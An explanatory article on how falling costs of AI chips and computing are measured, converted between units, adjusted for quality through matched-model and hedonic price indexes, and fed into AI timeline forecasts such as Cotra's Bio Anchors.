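# Falling costs of AI hardware and AI computing: how the trend series are built, adjusted for capability and used in forecasts

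## What a compute price series measures and why capability matters

In the AI industry, "compute" means computing power, the arithmetic that chips perform to train and run AI models. A compute price series tracks the cost of a given amount of that arithmetic from year to year. Forecasters use these series to estimate how much computing AI developers will be able to afford in future years. Economists use them to work out how much AI output has increased as AI spending has grown.

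Published rates of price decline differ widely. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which makes a unit of performance about a third cheaper each year. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the effective price of AI models' output falls about 94% a year. Both figures could be right because they measure different things. The first is based on the price of a chip divided by its rated speed. The second is based on the price of an AI model's answers for a constant level of model quality, so it also reflects improvements in software.

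### What AI chips do and why forecasters need their price

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers over many passes through data, and running the model, called inference, multiplies them with the user's input to produce an answer. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the steps don't depend on each other's results, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. AI chips are processors specialized for this kind of parallel arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally developed for video games), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

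The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One operation, or FLOP, is a single multiplication or addition, and the total number of FLOP measures the amount of arithmetic done. The speed on a chip's specification sheet is its peak performance, which real workloads seldom reach.

The price of computing enters a forecast through a division: a budget divided by the price per operation gives the number of operations a developer can afford. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, often called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI system, one with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, and then asked in what year somebody could afford it. As *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on compute forecasting, lays out, three factors set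 the affordable amount:

effective compute = (spending ÷ price per operation) × algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. For the price of computing, Cotra assumed that the amount a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100.

Because the terms are multiplied together, an error in any one of them carries through to the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, concludes that Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices but assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. That error is the main reason the forecast's central date, in the 2050s, now looks far too late.

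The same arithmetic can check recorded trends. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth of about 1.43-fold a year in computing per dollar. This is close to the 1.49-fold a year that Epoch AI estimates from chip sales, although the two estimates cover different periods.

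### From the chip to the finished task

A price series can follow a chip, an operation, a token, or a completed task. Each price after the first is derived from the one before it in this list.

| What has the price | How to calculate it | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Purchase price or hourly rent | Dollars per chip or per chip-hour |
| Operation | Chip price ÷ (FLOP/s × seconds of use × share of peak speed achieved) | Dollars per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
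| Token | Chip-seconds per token × rent per second | Dollars per million tokens |
| Completed task | Price per token × tokens used | Dollars per task |

The price of a chip is the easiest price to find and the least useful. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). The H100 cost six times as much but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so computation became much cheaper even though flagship chips became more expensive. Chip prices also exclude servers, the equipment that links chips into clusters, and data center buildings, which Epoch AI warns add substantially to the capital cost.

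*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a simple method to convert a chip's price into operations per dollar. Its example is a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and costs $40,000. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a year of nonstop use at peak speed yields about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which *GATE* rounds to 10¹⁸.

Chips last longer than a year and run below their peak speed. Cotra assumed that training runs achieve about a third of peak speed. At that speed, over a four-year working life, the same chip delivers about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, because the two corrections nearly cancel out. A renter doesn't need to estimate the chip's lifetime. At $2 an hour and a third of peak speed, a dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. This is less than the owner gets, but the rent also covers electricity, the building and the cloud company's profit.

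**The token.** Language models process text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the million tokens. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the chip time per token. The simplest case is a model that uses every parameter for every token, handles short texts and runs on a single chip:

chip-seconds per token = the larger of (2 × N ÷ C) and (p × N ÷ (b × B))

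Here N is the number of parameters, C is the chip's speed in FLOP/s, and the 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The second expression is the time the chip needs to read the model from its memory, where p is the storage per parameter, B is the speed of the memory, and b is the number of users' requests the chip handles together, so that one read serves all of them.

For example, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, needs 140 billion operations per token, which take 0.00014 seconds on the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s chip. A million tokens take 140 seconds and cost a minimum of about 8 cents at Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour. In 2024 the provider Fireworks charged 90 cents per million tokens for the same model, at about 150 tokens per second for each user. Much of the gap comes from serving each user quickly, which means spreading the model over many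 chips that then spend time waiting for one another. When Erdil accounts for those delays, providers' markups over the rent are less than a factor of two.

Memory matters a lot for price series because two chips with the same price and rated speed can produce tokens at quite different costs. If a chip has too few requests to fill a batch, or its memory is slow, memory determines the cost of a token, and doubling the chip's FLOP/s doesn't lower that cost.

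Users ultimately pay for an answer or a finished piece of work, and its cost depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the monthly price per token of the cheapest available model in each capability tier and found a downward trend of about 97% a year, or 35-fold. But the length of models' responses on benchmarks grew about 2.2-fold a year, so the effective price fell about 16-fold (35 ÷ 2.2), or the 94% they report. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) priced whole benchmark runs and found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

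### Price-performance, doubling time and log rate

Sources report the same trend in several units, which are easy to confuse. Price-performance is the performance a dollar buys, such as FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. Unit cost is its inverse. A 49% gain in price-performance reduces unit cost to 1 ÷ 1.49 of its old value, a fall of 33% rather than 49%.

The doubling time is how long price-performance takes to double, which is also how long the unit cost takes to halve. If it is T years, price-performance grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) a year, and the unit cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/T) a year. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years gives an annual growth factor of 1.32 and a 24% annual fall in unit cost.

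Economists often prefer the log rate, the annual change in the natural logarithm of a price. If the price halves every T years, the log rate is a fall of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by T. A log fall of r is a percentage fall of 1 − e^(−r), so a log fall of 0.51 is a fall of about 40%. Log rates add up over time, so three years at 0.28 make 0.84. They also have the same size in both directions, whereas in percentages a 24% fall in cost corresponds to a 32% rise in price-performance. Some sources instead count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which turns Epoch AI's 1.49-fold a year into 0.17 a year.

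| Doubling time | Yearly gain in price-performance | Yearly fall in unit cost | Log rate | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | 32% | 24% | 0.28 | 16-fold |
| 1.7 years (Epoch AI, chips sold since 2023) | 49% | 33% | 0.40 | 54-fold |
| 1 year | 100% | 50% | 0.69 | 1,024-fold |
| 3 months (Korinek and McKelvey, AI output) | 1,500% | 94% | 2.77 | about a trillion-fold |

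The last column shows why differences that look small matter to forecasters. After a decade, the same budget buys over three times as much computing in one of the top two rows as in the other. The bottom row is a good reason not to extrapolate very far from a rate based on two or three years of data.

### The adjustment problem

Suppose chip A costs $10,000 and does 100 units of work a day. A year later, chip B goes on sale for $15,000, rated at 300 units a day. The price of a chip has risen 50%, but the price per rated unit has fallen 50%, from $100 to $50. If chip B does only twice as much work as chip A when customers run their actual programs, the price per unit has fallen only 25%, to $75.

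The same pair of chips therefore gives three defensible price changes, which differ even in direction. The difference between the last two becomes large when extrapolated. If the price of computing falls 50% a year, the amount a fixed budget buys doubles every year and is 32 times as large after five years. If the price falls 25% a year, that amount doubles every 2.4 years and is about 4 times as large after five years.

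Converting a price of $15,000 a chip into $50 or $75 a unit is capability adjustment, which corrects a price for changes in what the product can do. Economists call it quality adjustment, and official statisticians have price index methods for it. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, gives the example of the US consumer price index for computers, which fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. This means that a machine with the characteristics of a standard 2005 computer cost about three-quarters less by 2018. Few people would have wanted such a machine by then, and hardly anyone's spending on a computer fell by that much.

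Inflation adjustment corrects for the changing value of the dollar, not for what the chip can do. If general prices rose 3% in the year between the two chips, chip A's price becomes $10,300 in the later year's money, and the fall per rated unit goes from 50% to about 51%. The effect in real data is similarly small. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is in constant 2025 dollars, and it would be 45% without the inflation correction.

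Many series correct for both inflation and capability. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) converts launch prices into 2024 dollars with the US Consumer Price Index, then calculates FLOP/s per dollar for 32-bit arithmetic, although newer chips often run faster in less precise formats. The price index adjusts only for changes in what a dollar buys in general. The series measures capability only through FLOP/s, so its quality depends on how well FLOP/s represents useful work.

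Rated speed can overstate useful work, because software, memory and the links between chips keep real programs from reaching the peak speed on the specification sheet. It can also miss gains in memory, networking or software. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their rated 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

Even a perfect measure of technical capability would not show how much that capability is worth. Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power may matter a great deal to users up to some point and much less beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge a similar limitation in their 94% figure, which is only as meaningful as the link between benchmark scores and economic value.

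For forecasting, the more practical danger is counting software gains twice. Cotra's formula has separate terms for the price of an operation and for algorithmic progress, but the 94% figure reflects both cheaper chips and better software. The double counting happens if a forecaster puts that figure into the formula as the price of computing and also multiplies by algorithmic progress.

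## Long-run records of the cost of computing

Some records of the price of computing start long before AI chips, with clerks adding columns of figures by hand. Forecasters like them because they cover a trillionfold fall in cost, so even large errors in single data points barely change the average rate of decline. But the machines did very different work, so that rate depends on how a researcher compares them.

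### Nordhaus's performance scale

Several later series build on the work of the Yale economist William Nordhaus. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) gathers prices and performance for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006, and rates each in computations per second. A person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds, scores 1.

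No single test works for all 253 devices, so Nordhaus linked several. Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so he started from their time per addition. For computers up to about 1975 he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which combines memory, calculation time, input-output time and word length (the number of digits a machine handles at once). For later machines he used benchmarks, mainly those of SPEC, an industry body that times computers on a set of real programs.

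A formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec connects the early machines to the later ones. It needs only figures that survive for almost every computer:

computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The top line approximates the information a machine handles in one operation. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

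Errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked its two ends against each other. A colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. With those times, Moravec's formula gives the Dell a speed 470 billion times that of a person, and the chained scale gives 410 billion times. The two results agree closely, though the check only tests arithmetic.

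### From purchase price to cost per computation

Nordhaus then spread each machine's price over its use. He charged 10% of the price a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, assumed 2,000 hours of use a year (7.2 million seconds), and added running costs:

cost per million computations = (price × 0.20 ÷ 7,200,000 + running cost per second) ÷ millions of computations per second

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier version of the study, lists the CDC 6600, for example, a 1964 supercomputer that cost $32 million in 1996 dollars and did 35 million computations a second. Owning it cost $6.4 million a year, or 89 cents per second of use, so a million computations cost about 2.5 cents before running costs.

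A machine that runs day and night would cost about a quarter as much per computation as this method implies. This error doesn't affect the trend if it is the same every year, but it would if computers ran for more hours a day over time.

### The 1944 break and the rates by period

Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change every ten years from 1945.

| Period | Log rate of decline | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
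|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 0.006 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The prewar rate of change is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A test for the date of the break gives 1944, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, although the data don't rule out neighbouring years. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slowdown in the middle of the table.

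The fall in the cost of computing since 1850 is so large that its exact size barely affects the average long-run rate. Nordhaus gives the gain in computations per dollar as about 7 trillion-fold in his summary table and 2 trillion-fold in his conclusion. Over 156 years, that discrepancy changes the average annual log rate by only 0.008. Over five years, an error of the same size would change it by 0.25, which is more than the rate for 1975–1985. Grace (2017) ran into this problem when studying recent prices for the research project AI Impacts, because data points that are wrong by a factor of a thousand can still show a century-long trend but are useless for the last few years.

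### Moravec, Kurzweil and AI Impacts

Moravec's own series measures millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per $1,000 of computer. The version in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) covers 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. MIPS per $1,000 doubles every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. Moravec used the trend to forecast AI in *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998). He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, and expected home computers to reach that before 2030.

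Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, drew a similar chart, measured in calculations per second per $1,000, in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He estimated that this measure doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year at the century's end.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four long-run records: Nordhaus's series, one by Sandberg and Bostrom, one by Muehlhauser and Rieber, and a list on Wikipedia. It reports rates as the time for a tenfold gain, which is 3.3 times the doubling time.

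| Series | Unit, per dollar | Main data source | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | MIPS | His own list | 6.6 years until the 1970s, 3.3 in the late 1990s |
| Nordhaus, 2001 version | Standard operations per second | Moravec's list, extended | 5 years since 1940 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | Mostly Moravec's list | 5 years since 1940 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | John McCallum's list of processors | 5.6 years |
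| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | The same list | 7.7 years |
| Wikipedia | FLOP/s | Mixed, often uncited | 4 years since the 1960s |

Three of these series share Moravec's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts calls the Wikipedia table dubious. The table has only two entries from before 1990, and its price for 2015 was less than a tenth of the lowest price AI Impacts could find.

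### The same machines on different scales

Sandberg and Bostrom's two rates show how much the unit matters. Both come from McCallum's list, but one is a tenfold gain every 5.6 years and the other a tenfold gain every 7.7 years. Over fifty years, the faster rate produces a total gain about 270 times as large as the slower one.

The effect can be even larger for a single pair of machines. ENIAC, the first electronic general-purpose computer, dates from 1946 and did 5,000 additions a second. The CDC 6600, from 1964, did 3.3 million, or 660 times as many. In Nordhaus's 2002 data, the CDC cost 9.7 times as much after adjusting for inflation, so it did 68 times as many additions per dollar. The other two scales use the same machines and prices.

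| Scale | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions per second | 660-fold | 68-fold | 3.0 years |
| Moravec's formula | about 2,400-fold | about 240-fold | 2.3 years |
| Nordhaus's 2002 index | about 24,000-fold | about 2,500-fold | 1.6 years |

Moravec's formula gives a bigger gain than counting additions alone, mainly because it includes multiplication, which was ENIAC's weak point. Nordhaus's index for this period draws on Knight's formula, which gives much more weight to memory, and memory rose from about 80 bytes on ENIAC to almost a million on the CDC.

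All three are valid. Someone who only wanted to add numbers got 68 times as much for a dollar, and someone whose problem needed more than 80 bytes of memory got far more than that. The scales diverge less over the long run than this pair suggests. Nordhaus found that his index and addition speed grew at nearly the same rate from 1900 to 1978.

Modern benchmarks also give different growth rates. Nordhaus compared two tests of office software on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months. Performance per dollar grew at a log rate of 0.38 on one test and 0.24 on the other. The standard errors were about 0.2, so the difference could be noise. From 1992 to 2002, his index grew at a log rate of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for a spliced series of PC benchmarks.

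All of these benchmarks probably understate progress, because a test can only include tasks that the machines of its time can do. In 1966, Knight couldn't have tested computers on the physics simulations that SPEC included in its 2000 suite. A price index for today's tasks would therefore have fallen faster than Nordhaus's, but nobody can measure how much faster.

### Why the estimates for recent decades are slower

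AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) finds that FLOP/s per dollar for the cheapest hardware grew at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years between about 2011 and 2017. AI Impacts had estimated a rate of tenfold every four years for the previous quarter century. Taken at face value, these figures imply that progress became 2.5 to 4 times slower.

Part of that gap arises because the four-year figure is based mostly on MIPS and similar scales, while the new one uses FLOP/s, which also grew more slowly in the long record. Compared with Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7 years, the slowdown is only 1.3-fold to 2-fold.

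The 2017 estimate also uses different hardware and a different kind of speed from the older series, which mostly cover whole computers. It uses the peak rated speed of graphics chips for 32-bit arithmetic. Tracking a single number format can mislead when chipmakers change their priorities. AI Impacts, for example, found no progress in 64-bit speed per dollar over five years, and guessed that designers had sacrificed it for 32-bit speed.

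AI Impacts checked the result against Passmark, a website that collects benchmark scores and prices for graphics chips. The best values were erratic and AI Impacts suspected errors, so it tracked the 95th percentile of the 50 most cost-effective chips instead. That measure improved tenfold every 12 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* later found that the top graphics chips took 9.8 years to improve tenfold, just below the range.

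There was a real slowdown as well, at least in ordinary processors. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 with SPEC scores and processor prices. SPEC publishes a "speed" score for finishing one task and a "rate" score for running many tasks at once. For integer programs, the two give these yearly falls in cost:

| Period | Many tasks at once | One task at a time |
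|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 44% | 22% |
| 2005–2015 | 22% | 13% |
| 2015–2022 | 11% | 5% (not distinguishable from zero) |

(Coyle and Hampton print base-10 log rates with a percent sign. Their "25.4%" for the top left cell is a fall of 44%.)

The fall in cost slows in both columns. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chipmakers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. When that stopped, they added more processor cores, which helps much more when running many tasks at once than when running a single task. AI work is highly parallel, so the left column is the better guide for it. The rate of decline also depends on which chips are included. When Coyle and Hampton added graphics chips to their index for 2015–2022, the yearly fall was about 4% if those chips' share of use reached 5% and about 17% if it reached 50%.

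### Exponential or faster than exponential

On a chart with a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line. Moravec's chart bends upward, and he concluded that growth was faster than exponential. Kurzweil called it a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows. The difference between steady and double exponential growth matters to forecasters because the two curves separate quickly once extended.

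Nordhaus's rates offer some support for acceleration. He found two statistically significant changes in slope, speed-ups in 1945 and 1985. The slowdowns between them were not individually significant.

However, the result depends heavily on where the record starts and stops. A series that starts in 1900 includes four decades of little progress and then rapid progress, so any smooth curve through it must bend upward. In a series that runs from 1945 to 1985, the estimated rate of progress falls in every decade. Moravec's data end in 1997, shortly after the fastest decade in Nordhaus's table. With data up to 2022, the trend for ordinary processors bends downward.

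The prewar data are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. Moravec wrote that calculators became a thousand times faster than hand calculation between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus put the best prewar machines at 10 to 100 times hand speed.

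The choice of machines affects the measured fall in cost even after the war, because early computers varied so much. In Nordhaus's 2002 data, a million computations cost $19,100 on a Bell Labs relay machine of 1947 and $14.70 on the IBM 604 of 1948. The cost fell at a log rate of 0.50 a year from the Bell machine to a 2002 Dell, but at only 0.37 a year from the IBM to the same Dell. By 1994 the machines in the data differed in cost by a factor of only about four. A series of record-low costs therefore tends to show a slower postwar fall than one that includes the expensive early machines.

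Records can also exaggerate progress, particularly at the end of a series. Wikipedia's list of the cheapest ways to buy a billion FLOP/s shows the price falling tenfold every 3.2 years after 1997. If its doubtful 2015 price is ten times too low, the price fell tenfold every 3.8 years instead.

I think the evidence fits a broken line better than a smooth accelerating curve.

Costs hardly moved before the war, then fell exponentially at a rate that more than tripled between one decade and the next, and fell more slowly for ordinary processors after 2005. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Moravec had lengthened his forecast to another 20 to 30 years by 2009, apparently because he thought costs had fallen more slowly since 1990. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for a slowdown that early, and Nordhaus's figures for the 1990s don't show one.

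## Official price indexes and how they hold quality constant

When a new chip replaces an old one, statistical agencies have to work out how much of the price difference comes from a better product and how much is a change in price for the same quality. They face this problem every month. The US Producer Price Index (PPI), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles from the prices producers charge, showed microprocessor prices falling 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated a fall of 42% a year over the same period. A chip of fixed quality that cost $100 in 2009 would have cost $78 four years later at the first rate and $11 at the second.

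The two indexes differ in how they hold quality constant. The source of the prices explains little of the gap, since Byrne and colleagues could reproduce the PPI's trend from the same Intel price lists they used for their own index.

### Average prices and matched models

The simplest measure of price is the average selling price, which is sales revenue divided by units sold. It doesn't hold quality constant. If customers switch to better and more expensive models, the average rises even when no model's price changes.

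A matched-model index compares only the products on sale in both periods. The statistician averages their price changes. Since each comparison involves one unchanged product, a change in quality can't distort it.

A matched-model index handles product turnover poorly. A new chip has no earlier price, so it enters the index only in its second period, and the index leaves out any improvement it offered at launch. The index also drops products that disappear and averages the price changes of those that remain. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, points out that the dropped products tend to be the ones that newer products have made obsolete, so their market value has fallen the most.

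Suppose chip A costs $100 in year 0 and $97 in year 1. In year 1, chip B goes on sale for $100 with twice the speed. A matched-model index uses only chip A, so it falls 3%. The lowest price per unit of speed falls 50%, because $100 now buys twice the speed. The average selling price falls 1.5% if the two chips sell in equal numbers in year 1, and doesn't change if everyone buys chip B.

### The time-dummy regression

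A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, so it can include products that were on sale in only one period. The most common version is the time-dummy regression:

log p = a + b × (quality) + d_t

Here p is the price of a product in period t, and a is a constant. The coefficient b measures how much price rises with quality. If quality is the logarithm of speed, b = 1 means a chip with twice the speed costs twice as much, and b = 0 means extra speed is free. The term d_t is the difference in log price between period t and the first period for products of the same quality. It is the coefficient on a "dummy" variable that equals 1 for prices from period t and 0 for all others. The price index is e^(d_t).

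Researchers can pool many years of data in one regression or run a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years and chain the results. The BLS overview *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* explains that pooling gives the largest sample, but computers change so fast that machines from different years may have little in common. Most recent studies use neighbouring periods.

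With chips A and B, the regression has three prices and three unknowns, so it fits exactly. In year 1, chip B is twice as fast as chip A but costs only 3% more, so b is about 0.04. With b this small, the regression adjusts chip B's price very little for its extra speed and shows a price fall of about 3%, the same as the matched-model index.

The cause is chip A's price in year 1. Few people who need speed would pay $97 for chip A when $100 buys twice the speed. Either chip A hardly sells at $97, or the seller offers discounts that don't appear on the price list. But a regression without sales data gives the $97 the same weight as any other price.

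One solution is to use only the launch prices of new chips, which requires enough new chips to estimate b. Suppose chip C, which has half the speed of chip A, also launches in year 0, at $50, and costs $48.50 in year 1. Among the year 0 launches, twice the speed costs twice as much, so b = 1. A chip as fast as chip B would have cost $200 at year 0 prices, but chip B costs $100.

| Method | Prices it uses | Fall in price |
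|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | A and C in both years | 3% |
| Regression on all list prices | A and C in both years, B in year 1 | 11% |
| Regression on launch prices | A and C in year 0, B in year 1 | 50% |
| Lowest price per unit of speed | The cheapest speed in each year | 50% |

A hedonic index isn't automatically better than a matched-model index, because it can also be badly wrong if many of its prices are out of date.

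### Three measures of notebook prices

Real data can show a similar spread. In *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index*, Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) split the change in the average selling price of notebook computers into the part due to price changes and the part due to changes in what people bought. They used sales records from thousands of stores and online retailers for 2017 to 2020.

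| Measure | Yearly change | From models on sale in both periods | From changes in the mix of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average selling price | +2.0% | −6.3 points | +8.3 points |
| Matched-model index | −6.6% | | |
| Average price per unit of quality | −11.0% | −8.7 points | −2.3 points |

The average price rose because buyers moved to more expensive notebooks faster than prices fell. For the last row, Haltiwanger and colleagues used hedonic regressions on memory, storage, screen size, battery life and other features to convert each notebook into a number of standard units of quality. On that basis, the change in mix lowered prices because buyers were moving to models that were cheaper for what they offered. The gap between the first and last rows implies that the average notebook's quality rose about 13% a year.

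### Mainframes and personal computers

For over two decades, the US national accounts held the price of computers constant. In Nordhaus's series, the cost of computing fell steeply throughout that time, so the accounts left out most of the growth in real computer output.

In the mid-1980s the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, worked with IBM on hedonic price indexes for computers and equipment such as disk drives. It introduced the indexes in December 1985 and revised its figures back to 1969. According to Feenstra and Knittel's *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, the government extended its hedonic adjustments to personal computers in 1991 and semiconductors in 1996.

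The designers of the IBM indexes already knew about the problem with older models' prices. Rosanne Cole and colleagues, whose 1986 study describes the method, were among several researchers who recommended using only mainframes' launch prices. According to Byrne and colleagues, two of the reasons were that sellers didn't cut the prices of old models enough to match new ones and that IBM's list prices might have left out discounts on older machines.

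Studies of personal computers used larger samples. *Price Indexes for Microcomputers* (1990), by Ernst Berndt and Zvi Griliches, analyses 1,265 observations of microcomputer models and compares indexes from various hedonic regressions. In the version published in 1993, Berndt and Griliches explain that if the market is in equilibrium, old and new models offer equal value, so an index of a subset of models should match an index of all of them. Otherwise the two indexes can differ.

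Matched-model indexes did reasonably well in some periods. Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport found in *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* that the average price of a personal computer fell about 11% a year from 1989 to 1992, while a matched-model index fell about twice as fast.

Matched-model indexes did much worse later in the 1990s. Pakes compared them with a hedonic index, using data on 150 to 250 desktop computers a year from 1995 to 1999. The hedonic index fell 15% to 19% a year, while the matched-model indexes barely changed. Only about one in six models was still on sale a year later, so a matched-model index left out the rest.

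### Microprocessors and sticky list prices

Computer makers replaced their models quickly, but Intel kept its chips on the price list for longer and, over time, became less likely to cut their prices. Byrne and colleagues tracked Intel's list prices for desktop processors from 2000 to 2013. Every chip launched in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within a year. That share fell to about 60% for chips launched between 2004 and 2009, and to about 20% for later ones.

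Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give the example of Intel's i5-6400, which went on sale for $182 in 2015. Its 2017 replacement, the i5-7400, was faster and also cost $182. A matched-model index shows no price change here, because neither chip's price ever changed.

Byrne and colleagues estimated hedonic regressions for each pair of neighbouring years, using the SPEC benchmark score to measure quality. They could match 177 chips to a score, about half of Intel's desktop range. To check that these chips were representative, they built matched-model indexes for chips with and without scores, and both fell steeply and then much more slowly.

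Byrne and colleagues used only the first four quarters of prices for each Intel chip. Intel may have kept its older chips expensive, in which case few people bought them, or it may have given large customers growing discounts that never appeared on the list. Nobody outside Intel could tell which was true, but either would make the old list prices misleading. Using only the first quarter would have reduced the risk of stale prices further, but it would have left a small sample and relied on the earliest buyers, who may not be typical.

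| Yearly fall in microprocessor prices | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI (matched models) | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all list prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, first four quarters | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, first quarter only | 54% | 46% | 47% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, first four quarters | 41% | 18% | 14% |

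In the first period, when Intel regularly cut the prices of old chips, the PPI fell faster than most of the hedonic indexes. The methods diverged only once list prices became sticky. Dropping old prices also has its largest effect in the last period, when it changes the yearly fall from 27% to 42%.

Economists disagree about whether the hidden discounts existed. Byrne and colleagues report that Kenneth Flamm, whose own estimates showed a slowdown after 2004, found no significant break in the relationship between Intel's list prices and the prices on a retail website. They reply that retail prices are a poor guide to what large computer makers pay, and cite a report that Intel's rebates to Dell totaled $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007.

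The 42% fall in the hedonic index is steeper than the fall in the price of a unit of performance, which was about 31% a year. The 31% combines an 11% annual fall in the list price of the average new chip from 2000 to 2013 with a 29% annual rise in SPEC scores for running many tasks at once from 2004 to 2013. The hedonic index fell faster mainly because it values each gain in speed at the premium charged for faster chips, which was steep. From 2006 on, b was between 2.1 and 2.9, so a chip 10% faster cost roughly 22% to 31% more.

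A simple ratio from Adams and Sawyer's data gives a still lower figure, a fall of about 10% a year in the price per point on the PassMark benchmark. Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 averaged 3,484 points in early 2009 and 11,221 in late 2019. However, these averages include old chips that were still on the list, and the comparison covers a later period.

The BLS has since changed its method. Adams and Sawyer report that it now calculates the PPI for microprocessors with a time-dummy regression that excludes chips more than 15 months old, a method close to the one Byrne and colleagues recommended. Forecasters who use the official series should therefore check which years each method covers.

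### Cloud computing

Companies increasingly rent computing by the hour, and a rental price has to be adjusted for the quality of the underlying machine. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2020), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, studied the prices of Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider. As Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, summarizes the design, they built hedonic indexes for computing and database services and a matched-model index for storage. For processor performance, they used Amazon's own rating of its machines, the EC2 Compute Unit (ECU). (Zhu's index for AI services also shows new products carrying nearly all of the fall in price.)

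In 2023, Steven Sawyer and Claire O'Bryan of the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a similar study of whether the PPI could use hedonic models for cloud services. At the time, when a cloud service changed, the BLS assumed its price had moved by the average for similar products. Sawyer and O'Bryan collected hourly list prices from Amazon, Microsoft and Google from mid-2017 to mid-2019. They then ran a time-dummy regression for each provider and each pair of neighbouring quarters.

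Amazon's quality-adjusted prices changed in only two of the eight pairs, falling 3% in the first and rising 7% in the second. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Google changed nothing for almost two years. When Sawyer and O'Bryan replaced Amazon's ECU rating with the characteristics of its processors, they found a 4% fall and a 7% rise. The similarity is useful because the other providers didn't publish a rating, and Amazon has since stopped publishing its own.

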